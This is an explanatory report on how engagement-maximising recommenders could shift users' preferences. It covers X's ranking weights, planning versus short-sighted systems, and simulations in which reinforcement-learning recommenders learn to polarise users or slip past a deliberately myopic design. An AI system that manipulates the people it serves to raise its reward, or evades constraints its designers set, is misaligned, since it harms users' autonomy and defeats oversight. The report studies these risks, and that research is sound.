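# How a capable recommender could influence its users

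## What a recommender does and what it is trained to maximise

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that chooses which items to show each user from a much larger collection, and in what order. The items may be posts, videos, songs, products or possible partners. Facebook, X, TikTok, YouTube, Netflix, Amazon, Spotify and Tinder all use recommenders. Users couldn't look through the whole collection, so the recommender's ordering largely determines which items they see.

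Most of these systems are designed to increase engagement, meaning measured user activity such as clicks, replies, watch time and return visits. In doing so, they may also influence their users. Influence is any change in a user's beliefs, preferences or behaviour caused by what the recommender shows. It can be welcome, as when a music service gives a listener a taste for jazz, and it need not be intended. EU law already treats harmful influence as a public concern. The Digital Services Act requires services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks they pose to elections, public health and minors, and it names the design of recommenders as a factor in those risks (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026, *A Code-Level Audit of X*).

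### From stock to feed

Platforms build a social media feed in stages. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation then narrows the remaining items, which may number in the millions, to a pool that could plausibly interest the user. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) uses a general description from Thorburn, Bengani and Stray in which this pool holds about 500 items. In the code that X released in 2025, it holds about 1,700. Ranking gives each candidate a score. Re-ranking adjusts the order based on how the items relate to one another, for instance so that a single prolific author does not fill the screen.

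The score is where the platform's aims enter. A statistical model, trained on records of what users did with earlier items, estimates the probability of each response this user might make to this item: a like, a reply, a share. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Suppose post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, while post B has a 2% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply. If likes and replies both have a weight of 1, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.07, so A goes first. If the weight on replies rises to 10, A scores 0.20 and B scores 0.52, so B goes first. With the same posts and the same user, the order flips as soon as a reply counts for more than twice as much as a like.

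In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) distinguish between estimating the probabilities, which is forecasting and can be right or wrong, and choosing the weights, which is the company's judgment about what each response is worth. They also point out that adding the weighted probabilities lets any response substitute for any other at a fixed rate, so a post that hardly anyone will reply to can still reach the top on likes alone.

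Platforms define engagement differently. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, writes in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that Facebook uses a weighted average of likes, reactions, reshares and comments, YouTube uses expected watch time, and TikTok appears to combine likes, comments and play time. Engagement is the main part of the score on these platforms but seldom all of it, because companies also subtract points for things they do not want. The simplified formula that Brown reproduces adds 1 point for a like, 3 for a comment, 10 for a share and 4 for expected viewing time, and subtracts 6 for a probable fake account, 7 for low-quality news and 10 for clickbait.

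### The weights X has published

Most platforms keep their weights secret, but X, then still called Twitter, published a large part of its recommendation code in March 2023. Its weights at that time were 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. Social Media Today also lists a weight of 75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with. A reply therefore counted as much as 27 likes, or 150 if the author engaged with it.

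Those numbers are out of date. In 2025 X brought Grok, its own large language model, into moderation, annotation and ranking, and in January 2026 it released a new system. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, a Grok-based model now works from the user's history of likes, replies and shares, without the features that engineers used to specify by hand. X published the weights for this system in August 2026, and they cut the reply from 13.5 to 5. The weighted sum itself survived the rebuilding. Applied to the two posts above, the successive weights give these scores:

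| Weight on a like | Weight on a reply | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 (X, 2023) | 13.5 (X, 2023) | 0.185 | 0.685 |
| 0.5 (X, August 2026) | 5 (X, August 2026) | 0.10 | 0.26 |

B scores higher under both of X's formulas, though by a smaller ratio in the later one. Real scores have many more terms. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the August code, counts about sixty predictions for each post, including whether the user will copy its link (a weight of 20) or report it (minus 234). The recommender then adjusts the sum. An author's second post in a feed keeps 62.5% of its score, and a post from an account the user does not follow keeps 75%. The recommender selects 35 posts from a few thousand candidates.

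The formula multiplies these weights by the predicted chance that this particular viewer will like or report the post, not by the number of likes or reports it has already received. Since reports are very rare, the predicted chance of one needs a large weight to affect the order at all. A popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes came from dividing 234 by 0.5, which wrongly treats the weights as applying to counts.

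The negative terms are the part of the score that registers a user's displeasure. Mick, a user who follows each release of the code, puts the August weight for tapping "not interested" at minus 43.2 in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. At that weight, B would lose its lead over A if the model predicted a roughly 0.4% chance of it provoking that tap. But an angry reply still counts as a reply, so a user who is annoyed enough to argue but doesn't press the button adds to the post's score.

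X keeps changing these weights. According to Mick, the weight on "not interested" had changed four times by December 2026, reaching minus 55.72, and the weight on a like was 0.708. This is one user's interpretation of the code, and X has not confirmed it. In October, X's owner, Elon Musk, announced models to predict how long people will look at a post and whether they will read it to the end. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time*, X had not disclosed how much these predictions would count.

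### Short-sighted and planning recommenders

Every term in the formula above concerns the user's response to the post being considered. A recommender that works this way is short-sighted, because it picks each item only for the response that item will get. A planning recommender instead tries to maximise total engagement over many future sessions.

Suppose a user has never taken an interest in chess. A comedy clip would hold this user for three minutes in each session. A chess lesson would hold the user for only one minute today, but would create a liking for chess worth five minutes in each of the next twenty sessions. Over the twenty-one sessions, the clips add up to 63 minutes and the chess adds up to 101. A short-sighted recommender shows a clip every time. A planning recommender that has learned the pattern shows the lesson, because the lesson changes what the user wants. The same arithmetic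 would apply to a more harmful taste, such as a taste for quarrels.

The usual way to build a planning recommender is reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system learns from the rewards that follow its actions. If r₀ is the engagement in this session, r₁ in the next and so on, the system learns to choose items that maximise the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later sessions count. With γ at 0 only the present response matters, and the recommender is short-sighted again. What reinforcement learning adds is a way of giving today's choice credit for what happens later. The system estimates the engagement to expect from a user in a given condition (these habits, this history), and then scores an item by the immediate response plus the estimated worth of the condition in which the item leaves the user. A short-sighted score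 has no place for that second quantity.

Training a recommender to pursue long-term goals is hard. Narayanan observes that platforms may care about revenue or satisfied users who return, but have no good way to tell how showing a particular post affects those goals, whereas every post yields some immediate feedback. A single video is one of thousands of possible reasons why someone opens an app next month. Training for long-term goals could in principle produce a recommender that plans ahead, but whether deployed systems do so needs separate evidence.

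### Why engagement is only a proxy

Even a company that cared only about its users' happiness could go wrong by maximising engagement. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a company to the host of a party. A guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips, so the host concludes that the guest loves them and refills the bowl. In fact, the guest was hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

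Their model divides the user into an impulsive self, "system 1", which reacts to each item as it comes, and a considered self, "system 2", which looks ahead and whose wishes count as what the user really wants. After each item there is a probability q that system 2 would still like more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. Each item also has a probability p of appealing to system 1, and when it does, the user goes on to the next item without deliberating. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. An item that system 2 wants is worth v on average, and the time spent on it could have been worth W elsewhere.

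It follows that the user consumes 1/(1−q) wanted items on average, and then a further p/(1−p) after having had enough. The net benefit of the visit is

(v − W)/(1−q) − W·p/(1−p)

With q at 0.9, v at 1.5 and W at 1, a user takes in ten items and comes out 5 units ahead if none of the items appeal to impulse. When half of them do, the session grows to 11 items and the benefit falls to 4. When 80% do, the session reaches 14 items and the benefit is 1. At 90%, a session would run to 19 items at a loss of 4 units, and because system 2 decides whether to open the app, the user stops coming. A company that monitored only session length would have recorded steady improvement until the user quit. The model thus reproduces the familiar case of a heavy user who suddenly deletes their account.

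Longer sessions can also mean that users benefit more. If half of the items appeal to a second user's impulses, but this user wants 13 items rather than the first user's ten, they will also stay for 14 and come out 5.5 units ahead. Measured engagement is the same for both users, but the benefit differs more than fivefold.

One can object to the model's assumption that the considered self is the true one. People who say they want documentaries and then watch pranks may be describing the person they would like to be. Brown, who follows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt in identifying people with the desires they endorse on reflection, would side with Kleinberg and colleagues. A more important limitation for this report is that the model holds the user's tastes fixed. Its recommender can exploit an impulse but cannot create one, so the model explains how engagement can diverge from welfare without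 any preference shift, meaning a change in what the user wants.

Companies know that their measures are imperfect and replace them from time to time. YouTube optimised for clicks until 2012, then switched to watch time after the site filled with misleading thumbnails. Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) announces tools that let Facebook users say in plain language what they want to see more or less of. Users can therefore express their system 2 preferences directly, though Meta combines these requests with what it infers from behaviour and does not say how much each counts.

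The gap between engagement and welfare matters more as recommenders become more capable. Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform to a party host serving chips, but remark that the host would have to be able to bioengineer the chips for maximum consumption to match a platform with so much content to choose from. A recommender can become more capable in three ways. It can predict responses more accurately, which lets it find the item that a particular person will be unable to pass over. It can plan over time, which lets it take the user's future condition into account. It can also write content, so that it is not limited to what other people have made.

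### How researchers study a feed from outside

Most of the evidence on what recommenders do to people comes from two kinds of study. One is the feed experiment, in which researchers randomly assign real users to different feeds and compare the outcomes. During the 2020 US election, for example, Guess and colleagues switched some Facebook and Instagram users to a reverse-chronological feed. Because assignment is random, a difference between the groups that is larger than chance would produce comes from the feed and not from the sort of person who chooses it. Of the two designs, only this one can show an effect on beliefs or wishes.

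A feed experiment measures only how one feed affects its participants compared with another, over weeks or months. If a thousand users get a new feed while millions keep the old one, the politicians and creators who write the posts have no reason to change their habits, and the participants' friends keep sharing what they shared before. A null result is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a platform changed the feed for everyone, or what would have happened if it had never ranked posts by engagement.

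In an automated-account audit, researchers use scripted accounts, often called sock puppets, instead of real users. They program each account to behave in a set way and record what the platform recommends to it, which they can do without the company's cooperation. If two accounts differ only in that one watches a conspiracy video to the end, any consistent difference in their later recommendations must come from that viewing. But scripts have no beliefs to change, and a script that always watches the next recommended video may follow a path that few people would take. These audits show what a platform would recommend in response to a particular pattern of behaviour, but researchers need other data to find out how many people behave that way and how the material affects them.

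Bekavac and Mayer add that observing only a system's outputs can show how it behaves but not why. Reading the code should help, but hardly any researchers have had the chance. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits, only one of which had inspected source code, and that one did not concern a recommender. When they examined the roughly 615,000 lines of code that X released in 2025, they found 13 places where the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting that X had left out. X has since published its weights, but Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that it still withholds the Grok systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the published code is the code X runs. Even complete code may be less informative than the data the system is trained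 on. In a commentary on the 2023 release, Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, Narayanan argues that two different algorithms trained on the same records of user behaviour will generally act more alike than one algorithm trained on two different sets of records.

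## How maximising engagement could produce influence nobody designed

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the best-known argument that a recommender could change its users without anyone intending it. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he considers a system designed to maximise the probability that users click on what it shows them. Russell thinks the system can do this better by changing people so that their clicks are easier to predict than by simply showing them things they like. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the system gains by making its users more extreme. In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, zdgroff (2021) quotes the passage and asks what evidence supports it.

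Russell's argument has four premises:

1. What a recommender shows people can change what they later click on.
2. Some of the people it changes engage more than they would have done otherwise.
3. The system can detect the connection between showing an item and the later engagement.
4. Its training rewards it for that later engagement.

If premises 1, 2 and 4 are true, the recommender has an incentive to influence its users, in the sense that changing them would raise the score it is trained to maximise. If premise 3 is also true, we should expect a recommender with enough training to act on that incentive.

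Russell's emphasis on predictability needs a small correction. A user who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but is no use to a system that maximises clicks. Such a system benefits from users who are very likely to click on some available item. Committed partisans may be such users, but they would help the system by clicking often on partisan material, not simply by being predictable.

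Premise 4 is more doubtful. Russell writes that the algorithm learns to modify the user's mind "like any rational entity", but a short-sighted recommender is rewarded only for the present click, so his argument applies directly only to recommenders that plan. Maximising engagement could also change users in four other ways. A short-sighted recommender may change them as a side effect. Its choices and their reactions may reinforce each other. A company may keep whichever version of its system scores best on engagement, and that may be the version that changes users most. Content creators may adapt to what the recommender promotes.

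### A worked example

Suppose a news app shows each user one story a day. Users click on balanced stories 30% of the time and on sensational ones 25% of the time. But seeing one sensational story makes a user like them more, and from the next day the user clicks on them 45% of the time.

A short-sighted recommender shows balanced news because it yields 0.30 expected clicks per user on the first day, compared with 0.25 for sensational news. Over two days it collects 0.60 expected clicks per user. A recommender that plans over both days shows sensational news twice and collects 0.25 + 0.45 = 0.70, because it loses 0.05 of a click on the first day and gains 0.15 on the second.

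Let s be the rise in the click rate for sensational news, which is 0.20 here. Over T days, balanced news brings in 0.30T clicks, while sensational news brings in 0.25 + (T − 1)(0.25 + s). Sensational news does better when (T − 1)s is greater than 0.05T, or in other words when

s > 0.05 + 0.05/(T − 1)

The first 0.05 is the gap between the two kinds of story, which the shift has to make up every day. The second term is the first day's loss divided by the number of days that remain.

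| Days planned for | Clicks from balanced news | Clicks from sensational news | Shift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 | no shift is enough |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.100 |
| 7 | 2.10 | 2.95 | 0.058 |
| 30 | 9.00 | 13.30 | 0.052 |

A longer horizon makes smaller shifts worth causing, but only down to 0.05. Below that, the user still clicks on sensational stories less than 30% of the time, so balanced news gets more clicks over any horizon. If we replace the fixed number of days with γ, the weight on later sessions, the shift s must exceed 0.05/γ. A shift of 0.056 is therefore enough at γ = 0.9, while no shift is large enough at γ = 0.

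A short-sighted recommender leaves its users alone only if it never experiments. Recommenders usually show some items at random, because otherwise they would learn nothing about items they had ranked low. Suppose the short-sighted recommender shows a sensational story at random on 5% of days and tracks each user's click rates. Once a user has seen one, the recommender compares click rates of 0.45 and 0.30 and shows this user sensational news from then on. About half of all users would switch within two weeks, and nearly four-fifths within thirty days.

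Both recommenders end up showing most people sensational news, but the planner accepts less engagement at first to get there, and will favour whichever story changes people in the way that most increases their later engagement. The short-sighted recommender only makes use of changes that have already happened.

### Side effects and feedback loops

X is a recent example of a short-sighted score with an unwanted side effect. In August 2026 Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, wrote that angry replies had been causing people to see more ragebait, meaning posts that provoke anger to get a response. According to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, Bier said the model that predicts replies was the largest contributor, and that X had since boosted its predictions fifteenfold for posts by friends. This mechanism only requires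 predicting the next reply. When a user argues with a post, the model raises its estimate that this user will reply to similar posts, and X shows the user more of them.

That is a loop in what the recommender shows. It becomes a loop in the user as well if the posts alter the person who reads them. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, worked out the mathematics of such a case. Their model has one user, whose opinion x on some issue lies between −1 and 1, and a supply of articles that each take a position p of either +1 or −1. After each article the user's opinion becomes

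a·x₀ + b·x + c·p

where x₀ is the opinion the user started with, and the weights a, b and c add up to 1. The user clicks with probability ½ + ½xp. Someone with an opinion of 0.3 therefore clicks on 65% of the articles in favour and 35% of those against.

The recommender is very simple. It records the click rate for each position, shows the position with the higher rate with probability 1 − ε, and shows the other with probability ε. It does not model the user's opinion or look ahead.

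Even so, it usually settles on one side. The user's opinion then approaches a long-run average of

(a·x₀ ± c(1 − 2ε))/(a + c)

with a plus sign if the recommender has settled on articles in favour and a minus sign if it has settled on articles against. In one of their simulations Rossi and colleagues set a and c at 0.15, b at 0.70, ε at 0.05 and the starting opinion at 0.3. With these values a random feed would leave the user at 0.15 on average. The recommender moves the user to 0.6 if it settles in favour, and to −0.3 if it settles against. The same person can thus end up on either side of the issue, depending on a few early clicks.

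The recommender also gets more clicks once the user's opinion has shifted. The user clicks on 50% of the articles in a random feed, 77% after drifting to 0.6, and 63.5% after drifting to −0.3. In Rossi and colleagues' simulations, most users ended up with more extreme opinions than they started with, and the recommender got more clicks from users with more extreme opinions. Adding randomness reduces both the drift and the click rate. With ε at 0.25, the user who would have reached 0.6 stops at 0.4, and the click rate falls from 77% to 60%.

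The model shows that a recommender can push people towards extremes without planning. We can't use it to work out how far real people move, because that depends on c, the weight a person gives to each new article, and Rossi and colleagues chose the value of c. They also assumed that a headline affects the user whether or not the user clicks on it, and that nothing else affects the user. Real users have friends, jobs and other sources of news, all of which would dilute the effect.

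### Recommenders that plan

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) examined the case Russell had in mind. They use "user tampering" to mean a recommender changing a user's opinions as part of a policy for maximising long-term engagement.

A recommendation can lead to reward by two causal paths. The user may see an item and click on it, as the designers intend, or the item may change the user's interests in a way that leads to more clicks later. Reinforcement learning gives credit for engagement that arrives by either path because the reward doesn't distinguish between them. The recommender can learn to use the second path without representing the user's interests, as long as certain early recommendations in its data tend to precede high engagement later.

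To test whether a learning system would learn the second path, Kasirzadeh and Evans built a simulation in which a recommender shows a user thirty political posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing posts and a 10% chance for each of the others. There are also moderate and centrist users, and the right-wing users mirror the left-wing ones. The simulation's only rule about influence is that when left- or right-wing users see a post from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on their own side's posts goes up, to a maximum of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research in which exposure to opposing views sometimes made people more partisan.

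The recommender was trained with Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning. The simple version used here provably converges on the best available policy. For left-wing users, the recommender learned a policy with three phases. During roughly the first quarter of the session it showed mainly centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed what kind of user it had. During the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing posts, although these users seldom clicked on them. In the second half it showed left-wing posts to the users, who were by then much keener on them. It did the reverse for right-wing users. It showed the centrist, whose interests it could not change, what the centrist liked.

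The middle phase makes sense as a way of giving up some clicks now to get more later. Each right-wing post shown to the strong-left user lowers expected clicks by 0.3, because the user has a 10% chance of clicking it and would have had a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post. If the user's click rate for left-wing posts then rises to the 75% ceiling, every later left-wing post brings an extra 0.35 expected clicks. The recommender followed the same policy when Kasirzadeh and Evans tested it on simulated users it had not been trained on.

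Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared their trained recommender with a cruder one, which chose at random for the first ten posts and then stuck with whichever source had done best. The cruder one earned similar engagement. They find this worrying, because training kept converging on the polarising policy even though a policy that did not aim at polarisation would have done nearly as well. But the polarising policy therefore gained very little engagement, and a company that knew this could forbid such policies and lose almost no engagement.

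The researchers wrote the polarising effect into the simulation, so premises 1 and 2 were true from the start. The experiment supports the step from those premises to the conclusion, because ordinary training produced a recommender that used the effect. Kasirzadeh and Evans found no ready-made remedy in earlier work on similar problems, though Micah Carroll and colleagues had begun to study how to penalise a recommender for causing preference shifts.

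Several platforms have reported using reinforcement learning. Facebook's engineers described a general platform for it, Horizon, in 2018, and a system that controls how often Facebook delivers recommendations in 2020. A commenter on zdgroff's post notes that Facebook had tried deep reinforcement learning for notifications. The commenter thought this choice of method suggested at least some short-term planning, but the paper did not show whether a short-sighted method would have worked equally well. Google's engineers reported in 2019 that they had tested a reinforcement-learning recommender on YouTube. In 2023, engineers at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, reported deploying one that aimed to shorten the time before users came back.

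Premise 4 is therefore true of some real systems. How much these systems could change their users depends on what they control. A system that decides when to send notifications may be able to create a habit of checking the phone, but it has little scope to change anyone's politics. There is more scope for that in a system that chooses which videos people see. None of these reports shows that a deployed system discovered a way to change its users' preferences and exploited it.

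### Selection among versions

A company that never uses reinforcement learning might still end up with a recommender that changes people, because of how the company chooses between versions. It usually runs an A/B test, giving two versions to randomly chosen groups of users and keeping the one that performs better.

An A/B test on the news app might compare a version that always shows balanced stories with one that always shows sensational ones. If the test lasts one day, the balanced version wins by 0.30 clicks to 0.25. If it lasts two weeks, the sensational version wins by 6.1 to 4.2. Neither version plans, and the engineers see only which one got more clicks and need not know why. Lengthening the test has the same effect as lengthening the horizon of a recommender that does plan.

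Retraining can add to the effect. When a company trains its next model on recent clicks, many of those clicks come from people whose tastes the current model has already changed, so the new model starts from those changed tastes.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether selection of this kind can defeat a deliberately short-sighted design. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's data that the system itself causes, as when a recommender changes the users whose clicks it has to predict. The paper calls the incentive to cause such a change hidden when the system trains as if the incentive did not exist. Making a system short-sighted is one way to hide the incentive.

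Their first experiments used problems simple enough to make clear what a short-sighted system should do. In one, a learning program repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its present choice and its previous one. Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the present round than cooperating, so a program trained only on its immediate reward should defect. But having cooperated in the previous round adds 1, so a program that always cooperates earns 0 per round, while one that always defects earns −0.5. Cooperating resembles showing the sensational story, because it loses a little now and gains more next time.

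Ordinary short-sighted programs did defect, almost without exception. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many copies of a program learn side by side. At regular intervals, the procedure replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes the settings that control learning. The programs now often learned to cooperate, especially when the population was large and the intervals short. The reward for each choice was the same as before, but programs that happened to cooperate accumulated better results, so the procedure copied them.

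Q-learning sometimes failed the test even without a population. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, yet in three runs out of five the program went on cooperating 80–90% of the time. The program usually repeats its last choice, so most of its experience of cooperating came from rounds that followed cooperation, when rewards are higher. As a result, the method credited the present choice with a benefit that the previous one had produced. A company therefore cannot be sure that setting γ to 0 makes a recommender short-sighted.

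Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender. Showing a story to a type of user always increased that type's interest in the topic, and how often users came back depended on how much the top story interested them. The recommender's score was its accuracy in predicting clicks. This score fits Russell's remarks about predictability better than a count of clicks would, because a system that has to predict clicks benefits from predictable users.

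In a comparison of twenty trials with population-based training and twenty without, the training method made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made users' interests change faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps.

The recommenders that had gone through selection changed users less than the ordinary ones did when accuracy was low, and more only once accuracy exceeded 60%. A company could therefore test a weak version of its system, see no sign of a problem, and encounter one only after improving it.

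In these simulations, too, the researchers built in the effect on users. Population-based training also selects more strongly than A/B testing, because within a single run it repeatedly copies what the programs have learned. A company compares fewer versions, and less often, though it may continue for years. Krueger and colleagues tried to counter the effect by rotating the programs among separate copies of the environment, so that each one's investment benefited a different program. This worked well in the small problems but not in the news simulation.

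### Creators who adapt

A recommender can only choose from what people have made, and people make more of what does well. In the news example, once many readers click on sensational stories 45% of the time, an editor who looks at the figures will commission more of them. Even readers whose news appears in chronological order will then see more sensational stories.

In a November commentary, *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) calls ranking by engagement a selection environment. It rewards some messages, people who post learn what will spread, and the content available to everyone gradually changes. This could happen even if ranked feeds never directly persuaded anyone. An experiment comparing two feeds would largely miss the change, because both groups see posts drawn from the same supply. Clementson uses this to explain how mixed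 results on short-term persuasion could be compatible with serious harm.

Kevin Munger, a political scientist, thinks that social media's largest effect by far is the feedback that audiences give to producers. *What's Influencing Politics Online?* (DiResta, Lubin and colleagues, 2026) discusses a platform's algorithm and its trusted creators as distinct layers of influence. But if creators adapt to the algorithm, some of their apparent influence is really the algorithm's.

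The Wayfinder's *The Algorithm Is Your Asshole Boyfriend* gives one writer's account of adapting to the algorithm. She learned to edit video, tried hooks written by AI, and gave up evenings with her family to get reaction videos out in time. She refused to write clickbait or to post anything she couldn't support. One video that took her several hours got 788 views, when she normally expects a few thousand.

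This is a single anecdote, and she does not know why the video failed, but it illustrates why the process doesn't depend on any particular person giving in. If writers who refuse to exaggerate reach fewer people than those who agree to, the average post people see becomes more exaggerated, even if no writer changes how they write.

### Are the shifts large enough?

zdgroff accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell describes, but doubts that existing ones do. Making people more predictable is hard, on this view, so any benefit to the recommender would disappear in the noise. It would also be small beside the benefit of simply showing people what they already like.

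Noise is a weaker objection when the platform is large. Detecting a rise in click rate from 25% to 31% takes about 900 users per group, by the standard formula with the usual error rates (5% for false alarms, 20% for misses). Detecting a rise from 25% to 26% takes about 30,000 per group. Companies with tens of millions of users can easily run tests of that size. Crediting the right post for a delayed effect is harder, as Narayanan observed. Noise is therefore a serious obstacle to a recommender that plans item by item, but much less of one to a company choosing among versions, because the company only has to compare totals.

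Users' present preferences are a better reason for doubt. The condition derived earlier holds for any gap d between the click rates of the two kinds of story, and requires the shift s to exceed d + d/(T − 1). With a gap of 0.05, a shift of 0.06 is worth causing over a week. With a gap of 0.10, the same shift is not worth causing over any period. Nobody has published figures for d and s on a real platform, so it is hard to say how often the condition is met. If the recommender has plenty of content that suits each user, d is probably large for most items that don't, and zdgroff's objection probably succeeds.

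zdgroff also distinguishes changing what people want from telling them what exists. Someone who discovers a new YouTube channel and watches twenty of its videos may have had the same tastes all along. Another commenter, Ozzie Gooen, doubts that the line is so clear, and asks on which side of it a view about abortion would fall. The distinction matters for whether a preference shift has occurred. It makes no difference to the recommender's incentive, since the twenty videos count as engagement either way.

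### Do people just click on extreme content?

A commenter called reallyeli suggested to zdgroff a simpler explanation of why feeds might contain extreme political material, which is that people click on it. zdgroff agrees that this is the natural default explanation. Suppose that in the example, users click on sensational stories 35% of the time from the beginning. The gap d is then negative, and the short-sighted recommender and the planner show exactly the same thing, so we could not tell from the feed whether the system had learned to change anyone.

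Media Bias Detector's *examining media coverage of misinformation* cites work by Hosseinmardi and Watts in which users' own choices were the main reason they consumed extreme content. It also cites a more recent study in which only 0.4% of algorithmic recommendations led to videos from extremist channels. These results count against the idea that recommenders push reluctant users towards extremism. They are less informative about where the demand came from, since a person who seeks out extreme videos today may have acquired the taste from a feed earlier.

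The simpler explanation casts doubt on Russell's claim that the system *learns* to change people, but not on the claim that it changes them. reallyeli allows that people who click on extreme content may become more extreme and then click on more of it. This is the kind of feedback loop that Rossi and colleagues modelled. It requires no planning and may change people just as much as planning would.

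To tell the two apart, reallyeli proposes offering the algorithm two items, one that users are likely to click on and another that they are less likely to click on but that polarises those who do, as in the choice between balanced and sensational news. A recommender that repeatedly picks the polarising item is giving up immediate clicks, which a short-sighted score cannot explain. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's more general version of the test, a recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on people's preferences. Researchers can turn that effect off in a simulation and train the system again. They cannot do this with real people, which is one reason the question remains open.

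### Theory and data

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, reviewed the most widely read arguments for worrying about recommenders and concluded that they rested on armchair reasoning. Billions of very different people use these systems, and Shah thinks that theorising about effects on such a scale is only slightly better than guessing. He would trust even medium-quality data over it. When a commenter replied that companies have an obvious incentive to invest billions in systems that keep people watching, Shah answered that this justified investigating the hypothesis but was a poor reason to believe it.

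Shah also noticed that critics tended to treat everything as support for their view. If a platform changed its design under pressure, they took this as proof that the old design had been harmful. When an interviewer said to Tristan Harris, a prominent critic of technology companies, that WhatsApp also had bad effects despite having no recommender, Harris agreed that WhatsApp was terrible, as though this supported his case. It weakens his case, because harm that occurs without a recommender can't be evidence that recommenders cause it.

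Later evidence is mixed. The clearest evidence that a feed can change people comes from an experiment on X by Germain Gauthier and colleagues. According to The News Minute's *A few weeks of X’s algorithm can make you more right-wing*, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the ranked feed or the chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the ranked feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans favour, such as crime and immigration. They also followed more right-leaning accounts and kept following them after returning to the chronological feed, so the ranked feed still affected what they saw after they stopped using it.

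Other studies found little effect. Guess and colleagues changed people's Facebook and Instagram feeds during the 2020 US election and found no measurable change in several political attitudes over three months. Garrett (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, tracked the online activity of two large panels of Americans, one during that election and the other during the COVID-19 pandemic. He found no statistically significant link on any of the four platforms he examined between using social media and becoming worse at telling true claims from false ones. However, he measured use of the platforms, not how they ranked posts. People's tastes can also change a great deal without their becoming less accurate about facts.

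*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its algorithm after the 2020 election to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The report by Guess and colleagues on exposure to misinformation did not account for these changes. Some of the effects it attributed to Facebook's ordinary algorithm may therefore have come from the emergency measures.

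By Shah's standard, some parts of the argument are better supported than others. The X experiment is better evidence than armchair reasoning, and it supports premise 1, at least for one platform in one year. But Gauthier and colleagues compared a ranked feed with a chronological one, which doesn't show whether a recommender will give up clicks today to have a more profitable user next month. Testing that would require comparing a planning recommender with a short-sighted one on the same platform.

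## Selective exposure: showing one side and leaving out the other

Selective exposure means seeing a one-sided sample of what exists. Media researchers traditionally used the term for people's tendency to choose material that agrees with what they already believe. A recommender can produce the same kind of sample with much less choice on the user's part. Someone who subscribes only to conservative newspapers chooses a one-sided sample herself, but someone who follows newspapers of every political leaning can still get one if her feed ranks the conservative ones first because she clicks on them slightly more often.

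A user can end up with a false picture of an issue even if every article she sees is accurate, because she never sees the articles that would have complicated that picture.

### Echo chambers, filter bubbles and rabbit holes

People often use "echo chamber", "filter bubble" and "rabbit hole" interchangeably, but they describe different processes. In an echo chamber, the one-sidedness comes from the people a user is connected to, since friends tend to share interests and opinions. In a filter bubble, it comes from an algorithm that keeps recommending content like what the user has already seen and agreed with. *“Down the Rabbit Hole” of Vaccine Misinformation on YouTube* makes this distinction. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, reserve "rabbit hole" for recommendations that stay on the user's side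 and become more extreme over time. After a video in favour of a higher minimum wage, a filter bubble would offer more videos in favour of it, while a rabbit hole would move on to videos calling for the abolition of private business.

A user can be in an echo chamber on a platform with no recommender, or in a filter bubble that never becomes a rabbit hole. Liu and colleagues analysed real YouTube recommendations and found that extreme videos led on average to slightly more moderate ones.

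Studies disagree about echo chambers partly because they use the term for different measurements. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) examined what adult Facebook users in the US saw in the summer of 2020. The median user got 50.4% of their content from like-minded friends, Pages and groups, and 14.7% from sources on the other side. That is an echo chamber if the term means seeing more from one's own side than from the other. Most users were not in one under the stricter definition of seeing almost nothing else, since only 20.6% got over three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources.

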